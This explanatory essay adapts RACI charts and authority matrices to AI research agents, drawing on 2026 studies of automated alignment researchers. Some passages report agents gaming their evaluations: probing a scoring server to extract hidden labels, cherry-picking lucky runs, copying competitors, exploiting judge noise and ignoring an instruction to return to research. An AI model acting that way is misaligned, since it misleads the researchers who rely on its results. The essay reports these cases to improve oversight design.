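# Delegation-of-authority matrices and RACI charts for AI research agents

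## What RACI charts and authority matrices are

A RACI chart is a table that shows each person's part in shared work. Its rows are tasks or decisions, its columns are people or roles, and a letter in each cell marks the person or role as Responsible, Accountable, Consulted or Informed. A delegation-of-authority matrix is a table that lists kinds of commitments, such as purchases, leases and contracts, and shows which role may approve each kind and up to what amount or scope. Beyond that limit, the holder must ask someone else. RACI charts come from project management. Authority matrices belong to corporate governance, where nearly 90% of surveyed organisations have a policy of this kind, according to EY's *How delegation of authority (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency*.

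Organisations use both tables to settle decision rights. A decision right is the recognised power to make a given kind of decision for an organisation. The people who developed the tables had human staff in mind, but research groups now also give work to AI research agents: AI systems that carry out steps of research with tools and without step-by-step instruction. An agent may launch an experiment at three in the morning, use up computing time that a colleague was counting on, or hand part of its task to a second agent. Someone has to settle beforehand whether it may do these things, and who answers for the result if it does.

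### The four roles

*Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, a short training guide by Smith and Erwin, gives the usual definitions. The responsible role is the "doer", who completes the task, and several people can share it. The accountable role belongs to one person, who is ultimately answerable for the task or decision and has yes-or-no authority and a veto over it. Consulted people give input before the decision or action, in a two-way exchange. Informed people are told afterwards, in one-way communication.

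The Open University teaches the chart with a project of four tasks and five people, an example it credits to the Project Management Institute:

| Activity | Ann | Ben | Carlos | Dina | Ed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create charter | A | R | I | I | I |
| Collect requirements | I | A | R | C | C |
| Submit change request | I | A | R | R | C |
| Develop test plan | A | C | I | I | R |

Ben writes the project charter, and Ann is accountable for it and can reject it. Carlos, Dina and Ed are told once it is written. For a change request, Carlos and Dina do the work together, and Ben alone is accountable for it. Ed gives input before it goes out, while Ann is only told about it.

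A person's letter varies from row to row and need not follow rank. Gilmore and Nelson point out in *Responsibility Charting in Corrections* that a superior may act as a consultant to a subordinate on some decisions and only be informed of others. An organisation chart cannot show this because it has only one line between any two people.

### The charting rules

Smith and Erwin's first rule is that every row must have exactly one A. If a row has no A, nobody faces personal consequences when the job isn't done. If it has several, the people who sign off can blame one another, a danger that Gilmore and Nelson also describe. The accountable person may also do the work. In the guide's example of a family dividing up dog care, the same person holds both A and R in four of the seven rows.

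Another rule is that authority must accompany accountability. Someone who answers for a result without the power to say yes or no is answering for other people's choices. UConn's *How to do RACI charting and analysis* (2017) lists "I have the responsibility, but not the authority to get the job done" among the complaints that signal the need for a chart.

Smith and Erwin also recommend placing both A and R at the lowest feasible level of the organisation. A manager whose column is full of A's probably holds some that a subordinate could take. This recommendation can conflict with the rule about authority, because accountability is easier to pass down than the power to decide. A lower level should therefore count as feasible only if the junior person there can actually make the decision.

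The guide also recommends dividing a work process into ten to 25 activities. Fewer than that means the process has been defined too narrowly, and more means too broadly. Each activity should begin with an action verb, and vague entries such as "attend meetings" should be left out. The group fills in the R's first, then the A's, then the C's and I's, and keeps the C's and I's to a minimum because every consultation takes time. It then checks each column for many R's, which may mean that one person has too much to do, and each row for many C's, which may mean that the extra advice isn't worth the delay.

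Smith and Erwin say that much of a chart's value comes from the group filling it in together. They distinguish what a person thinks the job is, what colleagues expect of that person, and what the person actually does. Charting brings these three closer, but they then move apart again, which Smith and Erwin call "drift", so the group has to revisit the chart.

### From linear responsibility charts to RACI

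The format predates its name, and Gilmore and Nelson trace it to Alfred Larke's mid-1950s article "Linear Responsibility Chart" in *Dun's Review and Modern Industry*, which presented the chart as a new tool for executive control. Over the next two decades, the format for recording who does what became a method for negotiating it. Robert Melcher developed parts of the process by which a group fills in the chart in 1967. Jay Galbraith briefly described that process in a 1973 book on the design of complex organisations, and Richard Beckhard and Reuben Harris gave responsibility charting a section of their *Organizational Transitions* in 1977.

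Gilmore and Nelson illustrate the method with a case from the Michigan Department of Corrections, where Nelson was deputy director. In October 1976 the department split its field services into three regions and moved many decisions out of the central office. Problems surfaced within months. Staff listed 35 decisions, from leases to the return of parole violators, and each participant voted separately on the role every office was supposed to have in each decision.

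The participants had all worked under the same written memorandum on delegated authority, but their votes diverged widely, even on common decisions. On leases, ten thought the central office had to approve, although the reorganisation was meant to decentralise such matters. Nine thought the regional administrator's role was to approve leases, and seven thought it was only to advise. On the area manager's role, five voted for initiating the process and ten for consultation. After discussion, the group agreed that the area manager would initiate leases, the regional administrator would approve them, and the central office would not even receive notice.

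In the Michigan charts, A stood for "Approve" and marked the person who signed off on or vetoed a decision before it took effect, or who chose among alternatives the R had developed. In Smith and Erwin's guide, A stands for "Accountable" but still includes the veto. Training material from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) combines both meanings, defining the A as an "accountable person or approver".

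The letter A thus covers two functions, one before an action and one after it. An approver is the party who must agree before the action takes effect. An accountable person is the human who must answer for the outcome and bear its consequences, whoever did the work or approved it. In a small human team, the same person usually fills both roles, so the team doesn't need to distinguish them. Gilmore and Nelson divided accountability more finely than later guides do. In their scheme, the approver answers for bad decisions, and the responsible role answers for bad recommendations that others followed and for failing to act.

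RACI grew out of practice. In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) observe that tools like it do not rest on a sophisticated body of scientific literature. They still take these tools seriously because they let people express who they believe is accountable for what.

### The delegation-of-authority matrix

A RACI chart coordinates colleagues. An authority matrix also concerns outsiders, because it determines whose signature commits the organisation. Dartmouth's *Signature Authority Policy* is a published example from an American university. For general business transactions in its academic faculties and schools, it has three levels:

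| Size of the commitment | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Up to $350,000 | The dean, executive dean or chief operating officer of the school |
| $350,001 to $1.5 million | The dean, and also the chief financial officer or the executive vice president |
| Above $1.5 million | The dean, the chief financial officer or executive vice president, and also the president or provost |

A dean can approve a $300,000 contract alone, but needs one additional approval for a $400,000 contract and two for a $2 million contract. Sending a decision to a party with more authority is called escalation. Here the contract amount triggers it, so nobody has to judge whether the decision is important enough to escalate.

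Each entry in such a matrix grants authority, and a complete entry states who gives it, who holds it, for which action, within which limit and until when. Dartmouth grants authority to staff well below the deans. A lecturer can hold authority for up to $25,000, a research associate or research fellow for up to $100,000, and a professor or research scientist for up to $350,000. Purchases from research funds have separate limits. Any regular employee with purchasing duties on the project can spend up to $5,000. Larger sums need both the sponsored-projects office and either the principal investigator, who leads the project, or, in the lower bands, someone acting for the investigator.

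A RACI chart has no field for dollar amounts. A row reading "approve equipment contract" has the same A whether the equipment costs $3,000 or $3 million, unless someone splits the row. Dartmouth's authority matrix also requires three approvers for a $2 million contract, whereas a RACI row can have only one A. The two rules are compatible if the A means the person accountable for the purchase, who may or may not be one of the approvers.

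The matrix has legal weight because it records who can bind the organization. Under the *CEO/President’s Delegation of Authority* at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, a research university in Japan, senior executives with delegated authority can commit the university to "a legally enforceable obligation". They may pass part of their authority to their staff (sub-delegation), but they remain accountable for how it is used. Anyone who exceeds their delegated authority risks dismissal. At Dartmouth, a person who signs a contract without authority may be personally liable for it.

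An authority matrix leaves out most of what a RACI chart contains, such as who prepares the contract, who negotiates it and whose advice the dean should take. Many organisations therefore need both, and they must make sure that the person the chart names as accountable has enough authority under the matrix for the task.

### RAPID, DACI and DARE

Consultants have proposed several replacements for RACI, mostly because people who read the chart still disagree about who decides. McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* argues that people told they are "responsible" or "accountable" for a decision cannot tell whether they get to make it, so too many people end up with a vote or a veto, and delegated decisions gradually return to senior staff. Smith and Erwin's definition does give the decision to the accountable person, so the complaint is about how people understand the word in practice. McKinsey supports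 this complaint with the firm's experience but no comparative data.

McKinsey's alternative, DARE, divides people into deciders, advisors, recommenders and execution stakeholders. Only the deciders vote, and an advisor cannot delay a decision by demanding more analysis.

RAPID, from the consultancy Bain, has five roles, which are recommend, agree, perform, input and decide. It fills the same gap with a single decider who "commits the organization to action", though Bain does not present it as a fix for RACI. The A in RAPID stands for "agree" and carries no veto.

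DACI stands for driver, approver, contributors and informed. It clears up the vagueness of RACI's R and A by having one person move the decision along and another approve it.

### AI research agents

In Bain's scheme, an AI system can fill the input role, for example by forecasting demand, while a human buyer decides how far to trust the forecast and is accountable for the order. AI research agents do more than supply input. In computational research, they search the literature, propose hypotheses, write and debug code, launch training runs or simulations, analyse the results and draft reports. Anthropic has already run such agents as automated researchers. These tasks belong in the R column of a RACI chart. Some also commit resources, so the authority matrix applies to them too.

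The example here is an invented research group with 6 researchers, one of whom heads it, and 40 AI research agents, or almost seven per researcher. Together they may use 60,000 GPU-hours a month, a GPU-hour being one hour of work by one of the processors that train and run AI models. That is about what 83 processors provide running day and night, or 1,500 GPU-hours per agent. The group could draw up a RACI chart with a row for starting a training run, and an authority matrix that uses GPU-hours where Dartmouth's uses dollars. But both tables rest on assumptions about the parties in the columns and the number of decisions in the rows, and these assumptions hold for human staff but less well for agents.

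### What the tables take for granted

Both tables rely on roles changing slowly. OIST reviews its delegations at least once a year, and Dartmouth lists 25 amendments to its policy between 2012 and 2025, some of which only updated job titles. Smith and Erwin advise against charting any process that will soon change. They also recommend labeling the columns with roles instead of personal names, so that the chart remains valid even if new people fill every role. This is reasonable where an employer hires each new occupant to roughly the same standard. But an agent's role can keep its name while the model behind it changes overnight, and the new model may be better at some tasks and fail at others in unfamiliar ways. In the invented group, a single update could change the holders of all 40 agent roles.

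They also assume that someone can call the holder of a role to account. OIST delegates authority only to current employees, and every delegation lapses on the employee's last day. Such rules rest on an idea of accountability that political scientists have defined. In Staffan Lindberg's definition, as Kacianka sets it out, one party must account for its conduct in some domain to another party, which has the right to demand an explanation and to impose a sanction if none comes. Mark Bovens's definition also includes the possibility that the actor will face consequences. An agent can supply logs and an explanation, although somebody has to check whether the explanation is true. Sanctions are harder to apply to an agent, since it has no salary, post or savings to lose. Its operators can retrain it or switch it off, which may prevent a repetition but does not give the agent the kind of personal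 stake that liability gives a signer at Dartmouth.

The remaining assumption is that decisions are few enough for people to list and review. Smith and Erwin stop at 25 activities. The Michigan group had 35 decisions, so many that its members split them into three charts and voted on them in three sittings. A chart for agents need not be enormous, because one row can cover any number of decisions of the same kind. But where a row calls for an approver, that person has to review every case as it arises, and agents produce cases around the clock. If each of the invented group's 40 agents asked for one approval an hour, the six researchers would receive 960 requests a day, or 160 each.

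## Which research decisions to list, and how finely

The number of requests that reach the researchers depends on which decisions the table lists and which of those require an approver. A group drawing up its first table for agents therefore has to choose the rows before filling in the cells.

Research tasks are an obvious starting point because lists of them already exist. One is GAIDeT, a taxonomy researchers can use to declare which tasks they handed to generative AI. Its developers describe it in Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT*. It divides the work into broad stages, such as literature review, data processing and writing, and into small tasks such as coding, translation and proofreading. In The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), the developers explain that they call it a taxonomy of delegation to emphasize the human researcher's central role, since a person must remain accountable for the content even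 if AI helped.

GAIDeT is for disclosing what AI did. An authority table has to settle who may decide what before the work starts, and a task is often the wrong unit for that. "Coding" covers both writing a throwaway plotting script, which needs no permission, and changing the program that scores everybody's experiments, which affects the whole group. The rows should therefore be decisions, meaning choices that bind other people or use up shared resources.

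### The decisions in a research project

A computational project contains at least eight such decisions:

| Decision | What somebody has to settle |
|---|---|
| Choose the question | Which problem to work on, and with which models or materials |
| Fix the measure of success | Which score counts, on which data, and what would disqualify a method |
| Design the runs | Which hypothesis to test next, and with what experiment |
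| Spend compute | How many GPU-hours an experiment may use |
| Change code or data | Which edits to make, and whether they reach files that others use |
| Stop | When to drop an idea, and when to end the project |
| Interpret | What the results show, and how far they hold elsewhere |
| Release | What leaves the group, such as a paper, code or a trained model |

A group that uses agents has reason to treat designing a run, using compute and editing code as separate decisions, because it may want to delegate one and keep another. A researcher starting a job may do all three within ten minutes without needing to separate them. Two studies that Anthropic published in 2026 show which decisions researchers kept when they gave agents most of a project.

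### Weak-to-strong supervision, April 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents an open problem from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The goal is to find a training method that lets the strong model do well despite the mistakes in the weak model's labels.

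The score for a method was the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents posted findings to a shared forum, exchanged code, and sent their predictions to a remote server that returned a score. In five days they worked a total of 800 hours, cost about $18,000 ($22 per agent-hour), and reached 0.97. Two of the authors had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23.

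In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), humans chose the problem, models, datasets and scoring metric, and removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, analysed the results and decided what to try next. The humans also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

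The humans also had the final say on what the results meant. This made a large difference, because anyone relying on the 0.97 alone would have claimed far too much. When they applied the best method to new datasets, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on coding. When one of the top methods was transferred to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it improved results by half a point, which was within the noise.

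### Ten alignment failures, August 2026

The later, broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covers ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to find training methods that would reduce it in a small open model. Each method had one GPU and about 30 minutes of training. Work on each kind of misbehaviour ended after 48 hours or when the scores levelled off. The agents produced 1,601 methods at roughly $4 per agent-hour, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour.

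The agents' best methods closed from 26% of the gap to a perfect score, on sycophancy, to 96%, on reward hacking (meeting the letter of a goal but not its intent). Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents averaged 85% across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. The comparison favors the agents because they could test and revise their ideas, which the humans could not, and because each agent result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

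Again, the humans chose the questions and the measure. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were correct and that the benchmark drew out the behaviour it was meant to test. For each failure, they hid one benchmark from the agents.

They also set a threshold for side effects, which determined how much damage an accepted method could do. It disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's general abilities, but with test samples that size, only a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted as clear. The instruction-following score fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed. Such thresholds belong in the row for the measure of success, with the same person accountable for both.

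An AI monitoring agent had to approve changes to code and data. Before any training began, the agent read the program and approved it only if it used no benchmark data and copied nothing from the research agents or from larger models. The humans wrote these rules and left each approval to the monitor.

Chen and colleagues narrowed the agents' authority when they moved from small open models to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent, a Claude Sonnet 5, could create training data but could not propose new training methods, which kept each trial cheap and fast. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. In the table, this would split "design the runs" into two rows, with the agent creating training data and the researchers proposing training methods.

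| Decision | Weak-to-strong supervision (April) | Ten alignment failures (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Humans, who also gave each agent a vague direction | Humans, but agents chose their own directions |
| Fix the measure of success | Humans | Humans |
| Design the runs | Agents | Agents |
| Spend compute | Agents chose which experiments to run | Agents, within one GPU and about 30 minutes per method |
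| Change code or data | Agents, in their own sandboxes | Agents, after an AI monitor approved the code |
| Stop | Agents dropped weak ideas | Agents dropped weak ideas, and humans set the end of the run |
| Interpret | Agents analysed runs, and humans tested whether methods transferred | Agents analysed runs, and humans judged the final methods |
| Release | Humans | Humans |

The studies disagree about starting directions. In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began from a researcher's written idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and found similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. The August agents may have had less need of outside suggestions because they all began with a literature survey that four other agents had compiled. A group could reasonably try letting agents choose the direction, but neither study tested letting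 them choose the question.

Both studies also concern problems with an unusually clear score. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked weak-to-strong supervision for that reason and that most alignment problems are less neat. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Humans will therefore probably spend more of their time on the row for the measure of success as agents take over the rows below it.

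### Finding out what the agents decided

Humans can keep the job of interpretation only if they can find out what happened during a run. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact has described three cases in which this was difficult. In each, a handful of Claude agents worked towards a score, typically for about 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred results. Partway through a run, the team branched off an agent's conversation and asked it about its goal. A second model then rated how far the agent was still pursuing what the researcher wanted rather than just the score.

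In the first case, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed that one agent had killed its own run to copy a competitor, another had started optimising directly against the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates, hoping for a lucky score.

The second task was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour, that would survive further training. The agents reached the top of the scale almost at once, then devised harder tests and improved their methods against those. The team considers this by far its most successful run, and a repeat went much the same way. But the agents had chosen their own measure of success, a decision both Anthropic studies reserved for humans. Their reports also came to use so much private shorthand that the team struggled to verify the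 work.

The third task was to gather evidence for a blog post, which a language model judged. After about 150 submissions the text had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it to exploit noise in the judging. The team told them to go back to research, but they mostly kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. In a repeat that the researcher had dismissed entirely, the check-ins showed periods of real work.

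So the researcher was too trusting in one case and too dismissive in another. The check-ins are also weak evidence, since an agent can lie when questioned, and three cases from one team cannot show how common such behaviour is. Still, the cases suggest that examining how the agents got their results needs its own row, alongside "interpret the results". Otherwise the person accountable for the conclusions may look only at the scores.

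### Between ten rows and several thousand

With the companion row, the list has nine entries, so some can be split while keeping the total within the 10 to 25 activities that Smith and Erwin recommend. People have to agree on the table's contents, which is a reason not to split the entries much further, even though agents can look up a row in a table of any length.

Greer, Jordan and Sytch (2026), in *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights*, describe a global e-commerce company whose managers made spreadsheets with thousands of rows, each with its own RACI assignments. Teams looked at them once and never again. Greer and colleagues blame the lack of discussion beforehand more than the length. But length makes discussion impractical, since 2,000 rows at five minutes each would take about 167 hours of meetings.

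Having too few rows also causes trouble. At a medical technology company that Greer and colleagues advised, the chief executive, the head of human resources and the business-unit leaders all believed they owned decisions about headcount. "Headcount" covered several decisions, which were divided up after a debate. The finance chief became accountable for the yearly budget, and the head of human resources for the proposed total and for urgent senior posts outside the plan. The chief executive kept responsibility for hiring top executives, and business-unit leaders became accountable for filling approved posts and creating junior ones.

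These splits fall where the decision-maker changes. An extra row is justified only if it differs from the row it came from in at least one cell or limit. For example, "start a run on the small model" and "start a run on the medium model" belong in one row if the same agent may start both, with the same budget and the same person accountable.

### Role explosion

Designers of computer permission systems call this problem "role explosion". In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles, and employees get the permissions of the roles they hold. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank*, by Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, gives figures for Dresdner Bank in 2001. The bank defined a role as an official position plus a job function. Its 65 positions and 368 functions allowed 23,920 possible roles, but most combinations, such as a secretary who sits on the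 board, never occurred. About 1,300 roles were in use for some 40,000 users, or one for every 31.

The bank limited the number of roles by creating only those that somebody held. Its system could not express limits such as a 100,000 Deutschmark cap on the contracts a person could sign, and the bank wanted to add this. Creating new roles for five levels of signing authority could have turned 1,300 roles into 6,500.

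The number of roles grows fastest when permissions depend on changing circumstances, such as the time of day. In *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) show that access based on n yes-or-no attributes can require up to 2ⁿ roles, or 1,024 roles for ten attributes. They propose building roles only from attributes that change slowly and putting the rest into separate rules. With four slow attributes and six fast ones, this requires at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules, or 80 entries in total.

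In the version they favour, a rule can take permissions away from a role but never add any. An auditor can therefore tell from the roles alone the most that any employee could do. This is less flexible, because an exception that widens someone's access needs a new role.

An authority table for agents can borrow this design. "Start a training run" stays a single row with conditions attached, for example that the monthly budget has not run out and that the run does not write to shared data. Six such conditions could produce 64 rows if every combination had its own row, but they take up only six lines as conditions, provided that each restricts the agent regardless of the others. The Dresdner case shows that an organisation may need only a small part of the possible entries, and counting them can't be used to decide which distinctions are worth making.

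### When a split pays for itself

A simple calculation helps with that. Suppose a row covers N decisions a month, and a share q of them is risky. A risky decision goes wrong with probability p, and costs L when it does. The others are harmless. Reviewing one decision costs c, and we assume for now that a review catches every error. An extra row costs m a month in upkeep, because somebody has to explain, check and revise it.

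While the row is undivided, the group has to treat all N decisions alike. Reviewing them all costs Nc, and reviewing none leads to an expected loss of NqpL. A sensible group picks the policy with the lower expected cost, which is min(Nc, NqpL).

After a split, the group can review the risky decisions and let the others through. That is worthwhile if the expected loss from a risky decision, pL, exceeds the cost of reviewing it. The group then pays Nqc for reviews and m for upkeep, so the split saves:

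min(Nc, NqpL) − Nqc − m

Suppose a review takes four minutes of a researcher's time, which costs $10 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. Suppose also that 5% of decisions are risky, and that each of those has a 2% chance of an error that costs $5,000. The expected loss from one risky decision is then $100, ten times the cost of a review.

| Decisions a month | Review all | Review none | Split, review the risky ones | Saving before upkeep |
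|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $500 | $4,500 |
| 20 | $200 | $100 | $10 | $90 |

Agents can make enough decisions to move a group from the bottom line of this table to the top one. Giving training runs that write to shared data their own row costs $200 a month in upkeep, or 80 minutes of a researcher's time, and breaks even at about 45 decisions a month. If the six researchers in the invented group started 20 runs a month between them, without agents, one row would be enough. If each of the 40 agents started 25, the total would be 1,000, and the second row would be worth keeping.

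A more serious error strengthens the case for a finer row only up to a point. Doubling the loss to $10,000 raises the saving on 20 decisions from $90 to $190 before upkeep. The saving would still be $190 if an error cost $10 million, because without the split the group would review all 20 decisions for $200. However important the risky decisions are, reviewing the harmless ones alongside them is expensive only when there are many of them.

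The eight decisions differ in how often they come up. A group chooses a question, fixes a measure or releases a paper a few times a year at most, so each of these can remain one row, with a human deciding every time, however much is at stake. Designing runs, using compute and changing code or data come up hundreds of times a month once agents do the work, so the group should consider splitting those rows.

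The assumption of perfect review is too generous. If reviewers catch only a share r of the errors, rL replaces L in the formula. With r at one half, the saving at 1,000 decisions falls from $4,500 to $2,000 before upkeep. The calculation also assumes that a person or program can sort risky decisions from harmless ones before the action, at almost no cost. "Writes to the shared dataset" meets this condition because software can check it, but finding out whether an action "might mislead other researchers" would take as long as the review itself.

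Extra rows take work to maintain, and they can also make agents' research worse. Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which agents had to propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a small test, run the full training and then analyse the results. Agents did worse with this workflow than with none. Without prescribed steps, they first ran cheap experiments to check an idea's premise, whereas with the fixed sequence they moved to full training too soon. This evidence comes from development logs, and Wen and colleagues did not confirm it at full scale. A row also differs from a prescribed step, since it can leave the order of work open. Still, the result is a reason to keep "design the runs" as one row and to add separate rows where an agent's work touches shared money, code or data.

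### Decisions that nobody listed

Any table of this length will have gaps. Smith and Erwin list missing actions as a common fault in charts, and a "not sure, so take no action" attitude as a symptom of role confusion. An employee who finds no row for a decision may hesitate or ask a colleague, but an agent with a goal and working tools may go ahead without asking.

In the April study, the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Some used this to extract the correct labels, by changing the prediction for one test example at a time and watching whether the score rose. Agents also trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. On the coding task, where they had to predict whether a program was correct, they ran the programs to get the answer.

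The authors had not foreseen any of this. They patched the environment, and the agents found new ways around it. Capping submissions helped only when agents were limited to about ten in hundreds of hours of work. A group that permits anything its table doesn't list, and adds a row after each incident, will have the same problem. That default is also the kind of over-broad standing permission that has caused trouble with coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex.

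The opposite default is to forbid whatever the table omits, as in role-based access control, where a user has only the permissions that come with a role. But a strict prohibition would have ended Arcadia's backdoor run within hours, when the agents reached the top of the scale, because they would have had no authority to devise a harder test. A middle course is for the agent to ask permission and continue with other work until someone answers. This preserves good ideas that nobody planned for, though each one requires a review.

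The group can set different defaults for unlisted actions, depending on what the actions affect. An agent working in its own sandbox and within its own compute budget can do little harm to others, so it can take unlisted actions there without asking. It should have to ask before an unlisted action that affects the measure of success, shared code or data, or anything outside the group, especially if nobody could undo it. Under these defaults, the April agents could have tried any training method, but they would have needed permission to use the scoring server for anything except scoring a method.

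It also matters whether the default is worded as a rule or a standard. Legal scholars call a law a rule if its content is set before anyone acts, and a standard if its content is set only afterwards. "Ask before any important decision" is a standard, because the agent learns what counted as important when somebody complains. "Ask before writing to a file outside your sandbox" is a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats this distinction as separate from how detailed a law should be. Similarly, a default can be a rule and still fit on one line.

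Someone also has to receive the questions. Greer and colleagues mention a global energy company that added an appendix to its operating manual with criteria for deciding who is accountable when the chart leaves it unclear. They recommend, among other approaches, choosing whoever is closest to the decision and has the most relevant perspective. The agent itself is often closest but cannot be the accountable person, so the natural substitute is the researcher who gave it the task.

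If the group logs these questions, it can see which ones are worth adding a row for. By default, a person reviews every case, so a new row that lets harmless cases through without review saves Nc − Nqc − m. With the figures above, that is $9.50 per decision minus $200 for upkeep, so the row pays for itself once the same question comes up 22 times a month.

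## What each role means when an AI agent holds it

An AI agent can hold the Responsible (R) role much as a person does, but it can take on only part of the Accountable (A) role. The Consulted (C) and Informed (I) roles also serve a different purpose for an agent than for a person.

### Responsible

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon divides incident work between an AI agent and its engineers. In one case, an alarm went off because an AI model's responses were stalling. The agent diagnosed the problem, ruled out other explanations and recommended a next step within 14 minutes. The engineer on call read the diagnosis and gave the decision in one sentence. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, so it can do most of an investigation without changing anything. In a RACI chart, the agent would hold the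 R (responsible) for the diagnosis, and the engineer would decide on the response.

McDaniel (2026), an adviser at the research firm Gartner, argues that companies should list AI permanently in the R column, because they can't redesign work without acknowledging who does it. People who used to produce things now review them, which takes different skills. A chart that gives a researcher the R for code an agent wrote hides this change.

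It is less obvious whether the person who set the task should also hold an R. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) implies that they should, because its unit of work is a "human-agent cell" made up of one person and that person's agents, working context, tools, permissions and budget. The cell usually stays the same when agents are added or the model changes, but replacing the person means a handover. By contrast, *HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) gives software alone the R for each loan decision in its model bank.

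Loan applications come from customers, so no employee sets each task, but a researcher who tells an agent to raise a score has chosen the goal. If the goal is bad, the work will be bad however well the agent does it. A row can have several R's, so the researcher can hold one alongside the agent. The researcher then has a duty to notice if the agent has stalled overnight or spent a day on the wrong problem. Gilmore and Nelson held whoever has the R answerable for failing to act, which means little if the only holder is a program that has crashed. If agents start jobs under a standing instruction, the person who wrote it should hold the R for writing it, and the agent can hold the only R for each job.

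### Approving and answering

In a poll of 30 consulting partners, half said that the A (accountable) has the final say over a decision, and half said that the R (responsible) does. Colleagues can talk over such a disagreement, but an agent that wrongly assumes its R gives it the final say may act before anyone notices.

Even if everyone gives the A the final say, the letter still combines two roles, the approver and the accountable person. An agent can be an approver. It checks a request against rules and releases or blocks the action, as the monitoring agent did for code changes in Anthropic's August study. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design for company IT in which a program allows or refuses each action under rules that two people have signed. Such approvals work even if the approver has nothing at stake, because the action cannot go ahead without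 them.

Answering for a result takes more. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, review research on accountability from several fields and describe a process in which one party gives an account, both debate it, and the other party passes judgment and may demand a remedy. Remedies include sanctions, redress (putting the damage right), compensation, and a guarantee that the same thing won't happen again. Suppose an agent in the invented research group deletes a shared dataset. The head of the group could make these demands of the agent or of the researcher who is accountable for its work:

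| Demand | The agent | The accountable researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what happened | Can supply logs and reasons, though the reasons may not be the real ones | Can explain, and risks the job by lying |
| Accept a sanction | Can lose its permissions, but has no pay or post to lose | Can lose pay, position or reputation |
| Put the damage right | Can restore a backup and rerun experiments | Can order the repair and set aside GPU-hours for it |
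| Compensate those affected | Has nothing to pay with | Can give up time or GPU-hours, while the employer covers larger sums |
| Prevent a repetition | Can follow a new rule once someone has added it | Can change the rules and the agent's permissions |

An agent can explain and repair its work, but it cannot give anything up as a penalty or compensation. Jonathan Fox, a political scientist whose work Cranefield and Oren discuss, calls accountability "soft" if others can demand answers and "hard" only if they can also impose sanctions or require compensation. By this definition, agents can have soft accountability.

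A chart for agents should therefore replace the A with two entries, one for the approver and one for the accountable person. The professional services firm PwC Singapore already separates them, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In PwC's system, three agents draft sections of internal reports, and the staff who use a draft must review and approve it. Another employee, the "use case owner", remains accountable for responsible use of the system and for ensuring human oversight. If a reviewer lets a false figure through, the reviewer answers for that mistake, while the owner has to explain why the firm relied on this kind of review.

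The rule of one A per row then applies only to the accountable person, and a row can have as many approvers as it needs. Goujon's chart has two A's in the row for putting a policy into production, which shows that two people must sign.

### Why the accountable person should be human

IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. With so many people involved, it could become unclear who is accountable, so IMDA suggests duties for four groups. Leaders set the goals and the permitted uses. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and security teams set safeguards and try to break them. Users follow the policies, attend training and report faults.

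McDaniel bases the same rule on consequences. An AI system cannot stand before a board of directors to explain a compliance failure. If its error leads to a lawsuit, the company can fire the person who signed off on the output, but not the AI. McDaniel adds that this is true "for now".

Wang and Liu define a "responsibility anchor" as a person or formal role with the authority to accept or reject the remaining risk in a piece of software. Agents can produce changes and evidence, but only an anchor can accept the risk.

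In one example, an online shop adds a new status for orders that expire because the customer hasn't paid in time. Agents can quickly make the change in the code, tests and documentation. But a payment might arrive just after an order has expired, so even after the agents finish, the people in charge of orders and of payments both have to accept the change. Each answers for a different risk, so a RACI chart would need a row for each.

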